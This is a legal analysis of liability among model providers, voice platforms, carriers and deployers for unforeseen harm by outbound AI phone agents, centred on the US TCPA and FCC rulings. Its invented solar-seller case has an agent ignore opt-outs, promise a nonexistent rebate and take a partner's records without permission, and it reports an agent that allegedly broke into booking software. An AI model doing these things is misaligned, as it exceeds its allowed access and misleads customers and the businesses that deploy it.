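# Liability of model providers and deployers for unforeseen conduct by AI agents

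## The companies behind an outbound AI agent and how it can go wrong

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions, mostly without a human approving each one. An outbound AI agent phones or messages people for a business, interprets their answers and generates its next words or action. Businesses use them for appointment reminders, surveys, customer follow-up and sales.

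Few of these businesses train their own models. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes a market in which sellers of AI agents mostly get their models from outside suppliers or adapt open-source ones. When an agent causes harm that nobody at any of the companies intended or specifically expected, someone has to work out which company is liable, meaning legally required to pay. The agent itself cannot pay. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that software is not a legal person, so a court must look for a human or company behind it. Several bodies of law can determine who pays, including telemarketing statutes, contract, negligence and product liability, and the result for the same call can differ between them.

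### One call, company by company

Five parties take part in a typical outbound call. The deployer is the company that uses the AI agent for its own business. The model provider trains the model and supplies it to others. A voice platform often sits between these two and sells the tools for making AI phone calls. A telephone carrier connects the call, and a person answers it.

The deployer starts the call. On Vapi, a voice platform, a customer can run a calling campaign of up to 10,000 contacts. According to Vapi's *Campaigns overview*, the customer has to choose the AI assistant that speaks, the number it calls from, the people it calls and the hours in which it may call them. The number comes from a carrier such as Twilio, Vonage or Telnyx. Calls also carry a digital signature under STIR/SHAKEN, a framework against faked caller ID. According to Vapi's *Outbound Calling*, the highest grade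 of signature means the phone company has verified the caller's identity and right to use the number, while the lowest means it knows where the call came from but cannot verify the caller's identity.

When somebody answers, the audio flows back to the software. *Build an Outbound Telephony Agent*, a guide from the speech technology company Deepgram, includes a check at this point for whether a human or a voicemail greeting is on the line. If it is a human, the software runs a loop in which a transcriber turns the person's speech into text, the language model generates a reply, and a synthetic voice speaks it. According to Vapi's *Core Models*, a customer can take each of these components from a different company, and the loop should ideally finish in less than 500 to 700 milliseconds. At that speed, no employee can check a sentence before the person on the line hears it.

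Besides the transcript, the model receives a system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions on what the agent is selling, what it may offer and how it should behave. The deployer can also connect tools, which are functions the model uses to look up a customer record, book a visit or send a text message. Tools matter a good deal for liability because an agent that could otherwise only say something wrong can use them to do something wrong inside another company's computer system.

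The chain is sometimes shorter because it does not need a separate voice platform. On 2 November 2026, the model provider OpenAI opened outbound phone calls to all organisations that use its voice interface, according to its *Changelog*. In that arrangement, the carrier handles the phone network and OpenAI's voice model, GPT-Live, conducts the conversation. In OpenAI's example for developers, the deployer's own servers do any work that the voice model hands off.

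### What each company controls and what it can see

IMDA's working group of lawyers drew up a list of what each company in such a chain controls. For a phone agent it comes out roughly like this:

| Party | Controls | Can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training, safety tests, built-in guardrails, rules of use, the retirement of old versions; can cut off a customer's access | Prompts and responses, usually for a limited time |
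| Voice platform | The calling software, the link between the components, which customers it accepts, which checks it offers | Transcripts, recordings and the outcome of each call |
| Carrier | Phone numbers, the connection, the caller-ID signature | Who called whom, when and for how long |
| Deployer | System prompt, call list, schedule, tools and permissions, choice of model, day-to-day monitoring | The platform's call records and its own customer data, but not how the model works inside |
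| Person called | Whether to answer, hang up or ask for no more calls | A number, perhaps a business name, and a voice |

The provider thus has the most power over the model's general behaviour but knows the least about the job at hand, and the reverse is true of the deployer. The provider can still see some of how its model is used. By default, OpenAI keeps logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to detect misuse. It keeps them longer where the law requires it or where it reasonably needs them to protect someone from harm. Approved customers can keep their content out of the logs. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring for one model, GPT-6 Astra. It checks agents' work for signs of misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the people in charge want) and can stop a conversation for review, but it covers only some kinds of request.

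Even a provider with full logs may lack the context to spot a problem. A promised rebate looks like ordinary sales talk to anyone who has not seen the seller's price list. The logs are also kept for less time than a lawsuit takes. If a person asks for no more calls and the agent calls again three weeks later, a log of the first conversation that is kept for 30 days will be deleted about nine days after the second call. After that, the deployer and the voice platform hold most of the evidence.

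Platforms differ in how much they do to prevent calls to people who don't want them. Google Cloud's *Company Do Not Call list* describes a feature that blocks calls to listed numbers and logs each attempt. Vapi's *Campaign webhooks* describes an optional check in which Vapi queries the deployer's server before each call to confirm that the contact is eligible. Vapi doesn't place the call if the server rejects the contact, fails to respond or sends an invalid reply. Retell AI's *Lesson 18* requires customers to verify their identity before they can make outbound calls, but makes them responsible for ensuring that the people on their list have consented. HighLevel's *Voice AI Outbound Calling* warns businesses that the platform no longer checks consent.

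### The worked case

One invented case shows how the rules differ. A company that sells home solar panels builds an AI agent to phone customers. It uses a model from an outside provider, calling tools from a voice platform and a number from a carrier. The seller writes the system prompt, supplies the call list and chooses the agent's tools. Then the provider updates the model, and the agent does three things that neither the seller nor the provider intended or specifically expected:

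- (a) It calls 600 people, once each, three weeks after they told it to stop.
- (b) It promises 40 customers a rebate that does not exist.
- (c) It takes contact records from a partner company's system without permission, which costs the partner $200,000.

The people in (a) have mostly suffered annoyance, though they may be able to recover damages for each unlawful call under US telemarketing law. The customers in (b) want the rebate, or the money they would have saved. The partner in (c) has lost only money, since nobody was hurt and no equipment broke.

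Model updates reach deployers with very different amounts of warning. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster action, but as little as two weeks for a preview model. On 20 July 2026, for example, it announced that its voice model gpt-realtime would shut down on 20 January 2027. It advises customers to run representative requests through the old and new models and compare the results before they switch. However, OpenAI can reassign some model names to newer models. It did this with "chat-latest" on 7 October 2026, so software that uses that name can behave differently even though its owner has changed nothing.

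OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that a newer model improves on most measures but may do worse at some tasks, and said that customers can therefore fix their software to a dated version. A user quotes the statement in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. That protection lasts until the provider retires the version. A solar seller that had six months' notice and didn't compare the old and new models will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care than one whose model changed overnight under the same name.

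Ordinary faults could explain all three acts. VoiceAIWrapper (2026), a small vendor, offers a do-not-call feature in which the model sets a true-or-false field to record whether the person asked for no further calls. If an updated model classifies phrases such as "take me off this" slightly differently from its predecessor, the number could stay on the list and be dialed in a later campaign. The rebate in (b) could be a hallucination, a fluent statement with no basis in fact. A prompt that stresses savings without listing the actual discounts would make one more likely.

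The data theft in (c) is the least ordinary of the three, but it has a rough precedent. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reported that a man in Australia left it to his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took someone else's place. There, too, the agent pursued an innocent goal by a means the user had not asked for.

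The solar seller both built and deploys the agent, and IMDA treats a deployer that develops its agent in-house as a provider of the system as well. This matters because some statutes place duties on the "manufacturer" of a product or the "developer" of an AI system, and a company that thinks of itself as only a user of AI may fall under either term. Model providers can also hold more than one role. One that sells phone calling directly does part of a voice platform's job, and one that runs its own sales calls is also a deployer.

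### The legal terms

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused a loss of a kind a reasonable person could have foreseen. Much of the argument in the solar case would be about whether a careful seller would have tested the updated model before letting it phone anyone, and whether a careful provider would have caught the change in behaviour before release.

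Strict liability makes a party responsible for harm without proof that it was careless. Its best-known use is for defective products, where a manufacturer may have to pay for an injury even if it took every sensible precaution.

Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrongful act because of their relationship. For example, an employer pays when its delivery driver runs someone over on the job. Gabison and Xian note that the wrongdoer must have acted within the scope of employment, and that hiring an independent contractor does not trigger vicarious liability. A company can also be liable for its own negligence in choosing or supervising the people who work for it, but this requires proof that the company was careless.

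The word "agent" can be misleading here, because in law it means a person or company authorised to act for another, the principal. A telemarketing firm that the solar seller hires may be the seller's legal agent. The AI agent is software, and lawyers still argue about how far the rules for legal agents apply to it.

The partner's $200,000 loss is a pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. Many courts restrict claims for such losses in negligence and product liability. Oddly, the partner might therefore have a stronger claim for a $20,000 server that caught fire than for the $200,000.

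### Whom to sue, who pays in the end, whom to punish

The question of who is liable for an AI agent can mean any of three things, and the answers can be different companies.

Whom the victim can sue depends on the legal duties each company owes to outsiders. Contracts between the companies do not usually determine this, because a contract generally binds only the parties that made it. Even if the solar seller has agreed with the model provider to bear every risk, the partner company can still sue the provider if some body of law gives it a claim.

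Who finally bears the loss is largely a dispute among the companies and their insurers. Suppose the partner sues only the seller and collects the $200,000. The seller may then seek a share from the provider through contribution, which is a claim by someone who has paid the victim against others who are also liable. Or it may rely on an indemnity, which is a duty, usually set by contract, to cover another party's losses or legal costs. The indemnity may instead favor the provider. If the seller had promised to indemnify the provider, and the partner sues the provider and wins, the seller has to cover the loss even though the partner never sued it. If the seller is insolvent by then, the promise is worth little and the loss stays with the provider.

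Whom a regulator can punish is a separate question from who must compensate the victims. A fine normally goes to the state, and a regulator often does not need to show that anyone lost money. Axios reports that regulators can fine companies under the European Union's AI Act for failing to disclose certain AI interactions, so a company could be fined over a phone agent that harmed nobody. Public authorities also look beyond the company closest to the victim. More than a dozen US state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their request suggests possible action against a model provider under ordinary consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime law.

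## US telemarketing law and the 2024 ruling on AI voices

The 600 people in act (a) of the solar case lost little more than a minute each, and under most bodies of law their claims would be too small to bring. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), the US federal law on automated and unwanted calls, changes that by setting fixed damages for each unlawful call. The statute is in section 227 of title 47 of the U.S. Code, *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, has added detailed rules, and the current version is in *Delivery restrictions* in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations.

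Two subsections of the statute matter for a phone agent. Subsection (b) restricts calls based on the kind of voice or equipment the caller uses. Subsection (c) protects people who have asked companies not to phone them. A single call can violate both subsections, but the defences to each are different.

### The ban on artificial voices and the consent that lifts it

Subsection (b) makes it unlawful to call a mobile phone with "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the called person's prior express consent, except in an emergency. A parallel clause covers home landlines. The FCC may exempt landline calls from the consent requirement, and has done so for commercial calls that contain no marketing, such as appointment reminders, if the caller rings the line at most three times in 30 days and honours requests to stop.

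The subsection also restricts calls from an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer. Equipment qualifies only if it can store or produce numbers with a random or sequential number generator and then dial them. The solar agent calls customers from a list the seller supplied, so the claim against the seller will probably depend on the agent's use of an AI voice.

The FCC's rules set a higher standard for marketing calls than the statute does. The caller needs prior express written consent, which means a signed agreement that gives the phone number and clearly authorises the seller to deliver marketing to it by autodialer or by an artificial or prerecorded voice. The agreement can be signed electronically, and it must make clear that nobody has to sign it to buy something. A homeowner does not agree to AI sales calls just by entering a phone number in a form to get a quote for solar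 panels.

Callers have other duties even when they have consent. The message must begin with the name of the business responsible for the call, and a marketing call must offer an automated way to opt out, by voice or key press, within two seconds of giving that name. When somebody opts out, the system must add the number to the caller's do-not-call list and end the call immediately. An AI agent that responds to an opt-out by offering a final discount would probably violate this rule.

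### How a person revokes consent

A person can revoke consent by "any reasonable method" that clearly expresses a wish for no more calls. The FCC wrote this into its rules in 2024 to prevent callers from unduly restricting revocation, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2024). Some methods always count, including the automated opt-out on a call, a website or phone number the caller has set up for opting out, and the word "stop" in reply to a text. With other methods, such as a voicemail, the person has to produce evidence of the request, and the caller can then try to show that the method was unreasonable. The caller may not insist on a single method and must stop calling within a reasonable time, which can be no longer than ten business days.

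Even if the updated model misclassified the requests in act (a), the seller isn't excused, because the rule depends on what the customer expressed, not what the software recorded. The seller can't rely on the ten days either, because three weeks contain 15 business days, or a day or two fewer if there are public holidays.

Long supply chains make such errors more likely. In a 2025 order on a request for more time to comply with part of the revocation rule, the FCC noted the applicants' point that callers often outsource their calls and texts, so several companies must coordinate to stop them.

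### The do-not-call rules

Subsection (c) and the rules under it apply to marketing calls whether the voice is human or artificial. They prohibit sales calls to numbers on the national do-not-call registry, except to people who gave permission and recent customers. Each company must also keep its own do-not-call list, add people to it when they ask not to be called, and leave them on it for five years. A request to stop overrides the exception for recent customers, even if the person keeps buying from the company. If a voice platform calls on behalf of a business, keeps the list and loses a request, the business is liable.

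The differences between the two subsections look technical, but they decide most of act (a):

| | Artificial-voice ban, subsection (b) | Do-not-call rules, subsection (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Calls covered | Artificial or prerecorded voice, or autodialer | Marketing calls, including those by humans |
| Calls a person must receive before suing | One unlawful call | More than one within 12 months, from or on behalf of the same company |
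| Damages per violation | $500, or the actual loss if greater | Up to $500, or the actual loss if greater |
| Willful or knowing violation | Up to three times as much | Up to three times as much |
| Defence of reasonable procedures | No | Yes |

### What the FCC decided in February 2024

The TCPA does not define "artificial" or "prerecorded voice". In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them to skip the state's primary. On 8 February, the FCC released a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of how it reads existing law. The ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (FCC 24-17, 2024), confirms that the TCPA's ban on calls using artificial or prerecorded voices covers "current AI technologies that generate human voices". Callers who use these technologies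 therefore need consent, except in an emergency or where an exemption applies.

The FCC's main reason was that an AI voice is literally artificial, because no person is speaking. It also relied on an earlier ruling about soundboards, which let a live operator play recorded clips to the person on the line. The FCC had decided that the ban still covered those calls despite the operator's presence, and it applied the same reasoning to AI. It also cited Congress's 1991 finding that people consider automated calls a nuisance regardless of who makes them or what they are about. None of the companies, trade groups and state officials who commented opposed the conclusion.

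The ruling seems to cover even an honest AI sales agent with an invented voice, although most of its examples involve cloned voices and scams. The commissioners expressly refused a "carve out" for technology that claims to provide the equivalent of a live agent, and an AI sales agent fits that description. In their earlier inquiry, they had also described AI that interacts with people as though it were a live human caller.

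The ruling does not define an AI call, require callers to disclose that a voice is AI, or settle which company in a chain of suppliers counts as making the call. Its use of the word "current" also leaves room for argument about whether it covers later technology.

Robocalls with AI voices are illegal under the ruling unless the caller has consent, as the FCC's chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, said in a statement attached to it. A dentist whose patients have agreed to automated calls can have an AI agent phone them, just as the dentist could have used a recording. Many people took the ruling to mean that all AI robocalls are now illegal. The FCC (2024) encouraged this reading with a press release headlined "FCC MAKES AI-GENERATED VOICES IN ROBOCALLS ILLEGAL", though it wrote further down that AI voices are now "held to those same standards" as other robocalls, and noted at the end that only the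 full order is official. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) also corrected the media reports, noting that the ruling does not ban AI or require consent for using it to write text.

### The proposal to define and label AI calls

Six months later, the FCC proposed rules that would treat AI-generated calls as a separate category. The proposal, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), has the same title as the ruling. It would define an AI-generated call as any outbound call or text in which software such as a large language model produces the voice or the words.

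When asking for consent, callers would have to explain that it may include AI-generated calls, and a written agreement for marketing calls would have to specifically authorise AI-generated ones. At the start of each call, they would have to disclose that the voice is AI. The commissioners asked for comments on whether consent that companies had already collected should remain valid, and whether a special tone could serve as the warning. They also asked whether a definition was necessary, since the statute already covers artificial voices.

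The proposal would also exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to make their own calls, if the calls contain no advertising. The rules would still not cover AI that answers incoming calls, because the TCPA's voice ban applies only to making or initiating a call.

The FCC took comments until October 2024. On 20 July 2026, its rules on consent, identification and definitions still contained neither the proposed definition nor a duty to disclose an AI voice. Under those rules, the solar agent has to name the company it calls for but does not have to disclose that it is software. The proposal would not have prevented act (a) in any case, since customers who had told the agent to stop would only have learned that they were talking to a machine.

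In the autumn of 2026, the FCC was considering a request to loosen the rules for political calls. Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked for a waiver that would let political groups call mobile phones with artificial or prerecorded voices without consent. The group argued that such calls would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). Writing for the National Consumer Law Center, Rouzer warned of more unwanted calls and of deepfakes that mimic familiar voices (2026, *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*). The petition was still pending on 20 October, according to The Dispute Index (2026, *Political AI robocalls without consent*). The waiver would not cover commercial callers, such as a company selling solar panels.

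### What 600 calls cost

Subsection (b) makes it unlawful "to make any call" with an artificial voice without consent. The person called can sue without proving that the seller meant to phone them, knew about their request or was careless. An unforeseen software fault is therefore no defense to the basic claim, which makes the TCPA one of the harshest laws a deployer faces for unintended conduct.

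Suppose that the solar seller counts as the caller. (Whether a platform or model provider can be one too is a question that a suit against OpenAI has raised.) Suppose also that all 600 customers had given valid written consent before they revoked it, so that only the later calls were unlawful. The damages are then:

- 600 calls × $500 = $300,000
- 600 calls × $1,500 = $900,000, if the violation was willful or knowing and the court awards the maximum

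These totals assume that everyone recovers, which in practice usually requires a class action. They also assume that the seller originally had valid consent. If it didn't, and the customers made their requests during an earlier AI sales call, that call was also unlawful. The number of violations then doubles to 1,200, and the range becomes $600,000 to $1.8 million. Whether the seller could recover part of that amount from the model provider is a separate question of contribution.

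The seller's state of mind affects only whether the court can multiply the award, which requires that the defendant "willfully or knowingly violated" the subsection or the rules under it. Similarly, intent can add up to $10,000 to an FCC fine. The statute's list of definitions includes neither "willfully" nor "knowingly," so the phrase can be read in two ways when a software error causes the violation.

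The stricter reading requires that somebody at the seller knew these customers had withdrawn their consent, so a misclassified phrase would not be enough. The looser reading requires only that the seller deliberately launched the campaign with an AI voice, whatever it believed about the list. The grammar favours the seller, since "willfully or knowingly" describes how it "violated" the law, not how it made the call. The paragraph on FCC fines supports the customers' reading because it uses a different phrase, "with the intent to cause such violation", which suggests that "willfully or knowingly" requires something less. But Congress added that paragraph in 2019, so it is weak evidence of what the words meant in 1991.

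On either reading, the seller's position gets much worse once it learns of the fault. If a manager receives complaints after the first 200 calls but lets the other 400 go ahead, the first 200 might cost $500 each and the rest up to $1,500 each, for a total of up to $700,000. Customers could also argue that the seller knew from the start, because its transcripts contained every request and its own agent had received them. Whether a company knows what its software has recorded is partly a question of agency law.

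The statute allows courts to triple damages for a willful violation but does not require them to. In *McLaughlin v. McKesson*, a junk-fax case that later reached the Supreme Court, the trial judge refused to triple the damages. The appeals court reviewed that refusal only for abuse of discretion and upheld it, according to the Federalist Society.

Subsection (c) has a defence for companies that have set up, "with due care", reasonable practices to prevent unlawful sales calls. The FCC's rules add a similar defence for errors involving the national registry, but the company must have written procedures, trained staff, a list of numbers not to call and a copy of the registry no more than 31 days old. A seller would have a reasonable case if it had compared the old and new models, sampled the transcripts and had the voice platform check each contact before dialing.

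The statutory defence applies only to claims under the do-not-call provision, and subsection (c) states that nothing in it permits a call that subsection (b) prohibits. The seller's precautions therefore do not reduce the $300,000, although they may help persuade a court that the violation was not willful and so keep the amount from tripling.

### How McLaughlin weakened the ruling

Until June 2025, customers who sued over an AI call could treat the FCC's ruling as close to conclusive. Under the Hobbs Act, only federal appeals courts can hear challenges to the validity of FCC orders. Seven of those courts had concluded that trial judges must therefore follow the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

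The Supreme Court rejected that view in *McLaughlin* on 20 June 2025, by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, trial courts must interpret the statute themselves while giving "appropriate respect" to the agency's interpretation. The 2024 ruling remains in place and the FCC can still act on it, but a judge in a private lawsuit may now disagree with it.

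Judges have already used this freedom on other parts of the TCPA. The FCC requires written consent for marketing calls, but the statute requires only "prior express consent". In *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest*, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit therefore held that oral consent is enough, as the law firm Duane Morris reports in *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA* (2026). A federal district court in Maryland has also rejected the written-consent requirement. In those courts, a solar seller with a recording of a customer agreeing to automated calls may not need a signature.

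The break with the FCC is even clearer on text messages. On 14 July 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit held in *Steidinger v. Blackstone* that texts are not "telephone calls" for private do-not-call claims. Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not "Telephone Calls"* describes this as the first appellate decision on the question. An AI agent that sends unwanted texts could therefore cost its deployer less than one that makes unwanted calls, at least in some places. Holland & Knight (2026) cautions that the decision binds courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and that state telemarketing laws still apply. The decision also does not change the ban on artificial voices.

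The rule on revoking consent may be challenged next. Subsection (b) contains no procedure for revocation, so a defendant could argue that the FCC invented one. That argument would be risky for the solar seller, because the FCC also created the grace period of ten business days. In ordinary usage, people can withdraw consent whenever they like, so a judge who set the rule aside might conclude that the seller should have stopped calling at once.

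### Whether a live AI agent has an "artificial voice"

The largest question *McLaughlin* reopened is whether the voice ban covers conversational AI at all. New lawsuits could let judges answer it. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* reports a proposed class action, filed in a Texas federal court in July 2026, that accuses a Michigan law firm and two affiliates of using AI-generated calls to find clients. In November, *Honda Dealer Sued For 'Obnoxious' AI Robocalls* (Kalmowitz, 2026) reported a suit against a car dealer over AI calls to a man who did not want to sell his car. The claims in both suits are so far only allegations.

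A conversational agent composes each sentence after hearing the other person's last one, so "prerecorded" describes its voice poorly, and the dispute is over whether the voice is "artificial". *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025), an article on the telemarketing law website TCPAWorld, argues from the statute alone that the ban covers these calls. Congress banned calls with an artificial *or* prerecorded voice, so a company that generates speech in real time avoids only the "prerecorded" category. The article concludes that there is no viable argument for calling an AI-generated call anything other than artificial.

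The statute's wording also supports this reading, because "artificial" would add nothing to "prerecorded" if it meant only a recording. Speech synthesisers existed before 1991, so Congress had something other than recordings to regulate. In *Trim v. Reward Zone* (2023), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit described an artificial voice as including a human-like sound "originated by artificial intelligence". That case was about text messages, so the remark did not decide anything about AI calls, but it is a court's own reading of the statute, and *McLaughlin* does not weaken it.

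TCPAWorld nevertheless goes too far in ruling out any counter-argument. In February 2026, a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a claim about text messages because people in 1991, before texting existed, would not have understood "telephone call" to include them. A seller could similarly argue that "artificial voice" in 1991 meant a machine that spoke but could not respond, whereas an AI agent can answer questions and take a request to stop. The clause on home landlines supports this argument a little, because it covers an artificial voice used "to deliver a message", which fits a monologue better than a conversation. However, the clause on mobile phones does not contain those words.

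The case for coverage still looks considerably stronger. Texting was a new form of communication, while an AI agent makes an ordinary phone call with a voice that no human produces. In act (a), a court is also unlikely to accept that such an agent is less of a nuisance because it can listen, since the agent did not act on what it heard.

Calls that mix humans and software are harder to classify. In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, which Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026) reports was a failed claim over a text message with a video that the recipient had to choose to play. According to a summary on Mondaq, the court held that the ban concerns only the "manner in which a call is made or initiated". An agent that speaks first, as the solar agent does, seems to fit that description. If a salesperson opens the conversation and hands over to an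 AI agent a minute later, the seller could cite *Howard* to argue that a human made the call. The other side would cite the FCC's soundboard ruling, but a judge no longer has to follow that either.

A seller that avoids the voice ban may still violate the FCC's limit on abandoned calls. Telemarketers may not abandon more than 3% of the calls that people answer, and a call counts as abandoned if no "live sales representative" is on the line within two seconds of the person's greeting. Calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice are exempt if the person has given written consent. A seller that persuaded a court that its agent's voice was not artificial would lose this exemption. It would then have to argue that software is a live sales representative, because otherwise all its calls would count as abandoned.

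Still, the seller would gladly take that risk for act (a). Without the voice ban, the 600 customers would have to rely on the do-not-call rules, which let a person sue only after more than one unlawful call within 12 months. Each received one call after asking the agent to stop. Unless the earlier call was also unlawful, for example because the number was on the national registry and no exception applied, they would probably have no federal claim, and the $300,000 would fall to zero.

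## Who counts as the caller: sellers, calling platforms and model providers

The $300,000 bill for act (a) is based on treating the solar seller as the caller. The TCPA does not settle who the caller is, and it could also be the voice platform, the carrier or the model provider. Any of these companies is directly liable if it made or "initiated" the unlawful call, and can be vicariously liable even if it did not.

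The FCC explained both routes in rulings from 2013 and 2015. Since *McLaughlin*, judges in private lawsuits no longer have to follow those rulings. The statute defines neither "make" nor "initiate", so a court that rejects the FCC's reading has to interpret the words itself.

### What it takes to initiate a call

The 2013 ruling grew out of Philip Charvat's lawsuit against EchoStar, whose satellite television service DISH Network later took over. Charvat sued over 30 sales calls, 27 of them prerecorded. Independent retailers had placed the calls, and EchoStar argued that it was not responsible for contractors. The trial judge agreed, and the appeals court referred the question to the FCC.

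In its *Declaratory Ruling* (2013), the FCC said that a company initiates a call when it "takes the steps necessary to physically place a telephone call". Making a product that somebody else sells by phone is not enough. However, a seller could be so involved in a specific call that it counts as initiating it, for example by giving the telemarketer comprehensive instructions on the timing and manner of the call. Several states had urged the FCC to hold that a seller always initiates the calls telemarketers make to sell its products, since nobody would make them unless the seller paid for the sales. The FCC rejected this as too broad, because it would take in companies with only a tenuous connection to a call.

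Two years later, app makers wanted to know whether they were the callers when their software sent texts for users. The FCC's *Declaratory Ruling and Order* (2015) turned the earlier reasoning into a test with two parts. A court or the FCC looks at all the circumstances and asks who took the steps necessary to physically place the call, and whether anyone else was so involved in placing it as to be deemed to have initiated it. The results for three apps show how this works:

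| App | Message | Who chose whether, when and to whom to send it | Who wrote it | Was the app company the caller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouMail | Automatic reply to people who left a voicemail | The user, in the app's settings | Mostly the user; YouMail added a link for opting out | No |
| Glide | Invitation to join the app | Glide, which texted everyone in the user's contacts unless the user opted out | Glide | Yes |
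| TextMe | Invitation to join the app | The user, by tapping three buttons | TextMe | No |

Of the three apps, TextMe is the most useful comparison for AI calls. TextMe wrote advertisements for its own product, which the FCC called "a reason for concern". The FCC still treated the user as the caller, because the user decided to send the invitation, picked the recipients and pressed the last button. In the FCC's view, the user effectively programmed TextMe's dialer by making those choices. The FCC treated Glide as the caller because, in the version of its app that the FCC examined, the user had little or no obvious control over these steps.

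The FCC named other factors that can count against a platform, including whether it helps telemarketers block caller ID, wilfully enables them to fake it for fraud, or "has knowingly allowed" its clients to use the service for unlawful purposes. A company that offers neutral dialing software can therefore become a caller if it learns that a customer is using the service unlawfully and allows it to continue.

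Later decisions went both ways. In *Kauffman v. CallFire* (2015), a federal judge in California ruled for a texting platform whose customers wrote the messages and chose the recipients and times. In 2017, the FCC fined Dialing Services, a robocalling platform, $2.88 million for calls that customers made through it after the agency had warned the company. *FCC Reaffirms Potential TCPA Liability for Text Message Platforms* describes the analysis as case by case, so a platform may have to go through much of a lawsuit before learning whether it was the caller. In *Evers v. CampaignSidekick, LLC*, a man without a lawyer sued a company directly over unwanted texts and calls he received between May and October 2024, and a federal judge in Illinois dismissed only part of the case.

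By this test the solar seller initiated all 600 calls. It supplied the list, chose the hours and the number, and launched the campaign. The voice platform's software carried out those choices, much as TextMe's did.

The answer would be less clear if the agent could schedule follow-up calls. If the platform shipped its agents with automatic redialing on and the seller never noticed the setting, the platform's software would determine whom to phone and when, with little control by the seller, which is close to what Glide did. If the seller had switched the feature on, the seller would be more like a YouMail user who had set up automatic replies in advance. A platform that makes its customers choose the contacts and the calling hours, as Vapi does for its campaigns, is therefore also protecting itself from being treated as the caller.

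### When a seller pays for another company's calls

Many sellers hire a marketing firm to make their calls. If the solar seller had hired a firm that built and operated the AI agent, the firm would normally be the one that initiated the calls. The customers could then recover from the seller only if it was vicariously liable for the firm's calls.

In the 2013 ruling, the FCC held that sellers can be vicariously liable under both of the TCPA's main prohibitions. It reasoned that the seller is best placed to supervise its telemarketers, who are often insolvent, abroad or impossible to identify. DISH objected that this would make business risk unpredictable, but the FCC answered that a seller can select its telemarketers carefully, monitor them and require them to indemnify it. The telemarketer also remains liable for its own calls, so the victim may be able to sue both.

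There are three ways to connect a seller to a telemarketer's calls. The first, actual authority, requires that the seller agreed to have the telemarketer act on its behalf and under its control. In *Krakauer v. DISH Network*, a jury found that one of DISH's retailers was its legal agent when it phoned people on the national do-not-call registry, although their contract said that it was not. The jury awarded $400 for each of 51,119 calls, the judge tripled the damages to about $61 million, and the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the judgment in 2019.

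A seller can also avoid liability if it has little control over the company making its calls. In *Jones v. Royal Administration Services* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that a seller of vehicle service contracts was not liable for calls by a marketing company that worked for several sellers and largely ran its own operations. An AI agent could make this defence harder, because a seller that writes the system prompt, approves each tool and reads the transcripts controls the work in more detail than one that tells a human call centre to "sell our panels".

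A telemarketer has apparent authority when outsiders reasonably believe it is authorised to act for the seller and that belief comes from something the seller did, such as giving the firm a position that normally carries such authority. A private limit on that authority, such as a clause forbidding unlawful calls, is no defence by itself if the people called had no way of knowing about it. Kelley Drye's *FCC Opens the Door to Vicarious Liability for Third-Party Telemarketing* predicted that the FCC's examples of evidence for apparent authority would be the most controversial part of the ruling. The examples included letting an outside firm use the seller's trademark and enter orders in the seller's sales system.

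The argument has a weakness in cases about unwanted calls, because someone who is merely annoyed by a call has rarely relied on anything. In *Thomas v. Taco Bell*, a woman sued the restaurant chain over a text promotion organised by an association of Chicago-area franchise owners. The Ninth Circuit rejected her claim in 2014, partly because she had not shown that she relied on any appearance of authority. The 40 customers in act (b) could show reliance more easily, since they might have signed up for solar panels because of the promised rebate, but their claim would mostly rest on other bodies of law.

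A seller that knowingly accepts the benefits of unauthorised calls can ratify them and become liable as though it had approved them in advance. The FCC gives the example of a seller that knows its telemarketer keeps breaking the rules but does not end the relationship. In *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that a jury could find ratification where a student loan guarantor kept accepting the benefits of debt collectors' work despite knowing about their unlawful calling practices. In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services* (2018), the same court refused to hold lenders liable for texts sent by a marketer who was not their agent and had not claimed to be. The lenders also could not have ratified the texts because they did not know about them.

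Of the three, ratification best fits unforeseen conduct. If the hired firm's AI agent starts calling people who have opted out, the seller has not ratified those calls at the outset, but it may have done so by the end of the week if it has read the complaints and is still accepting the leads.

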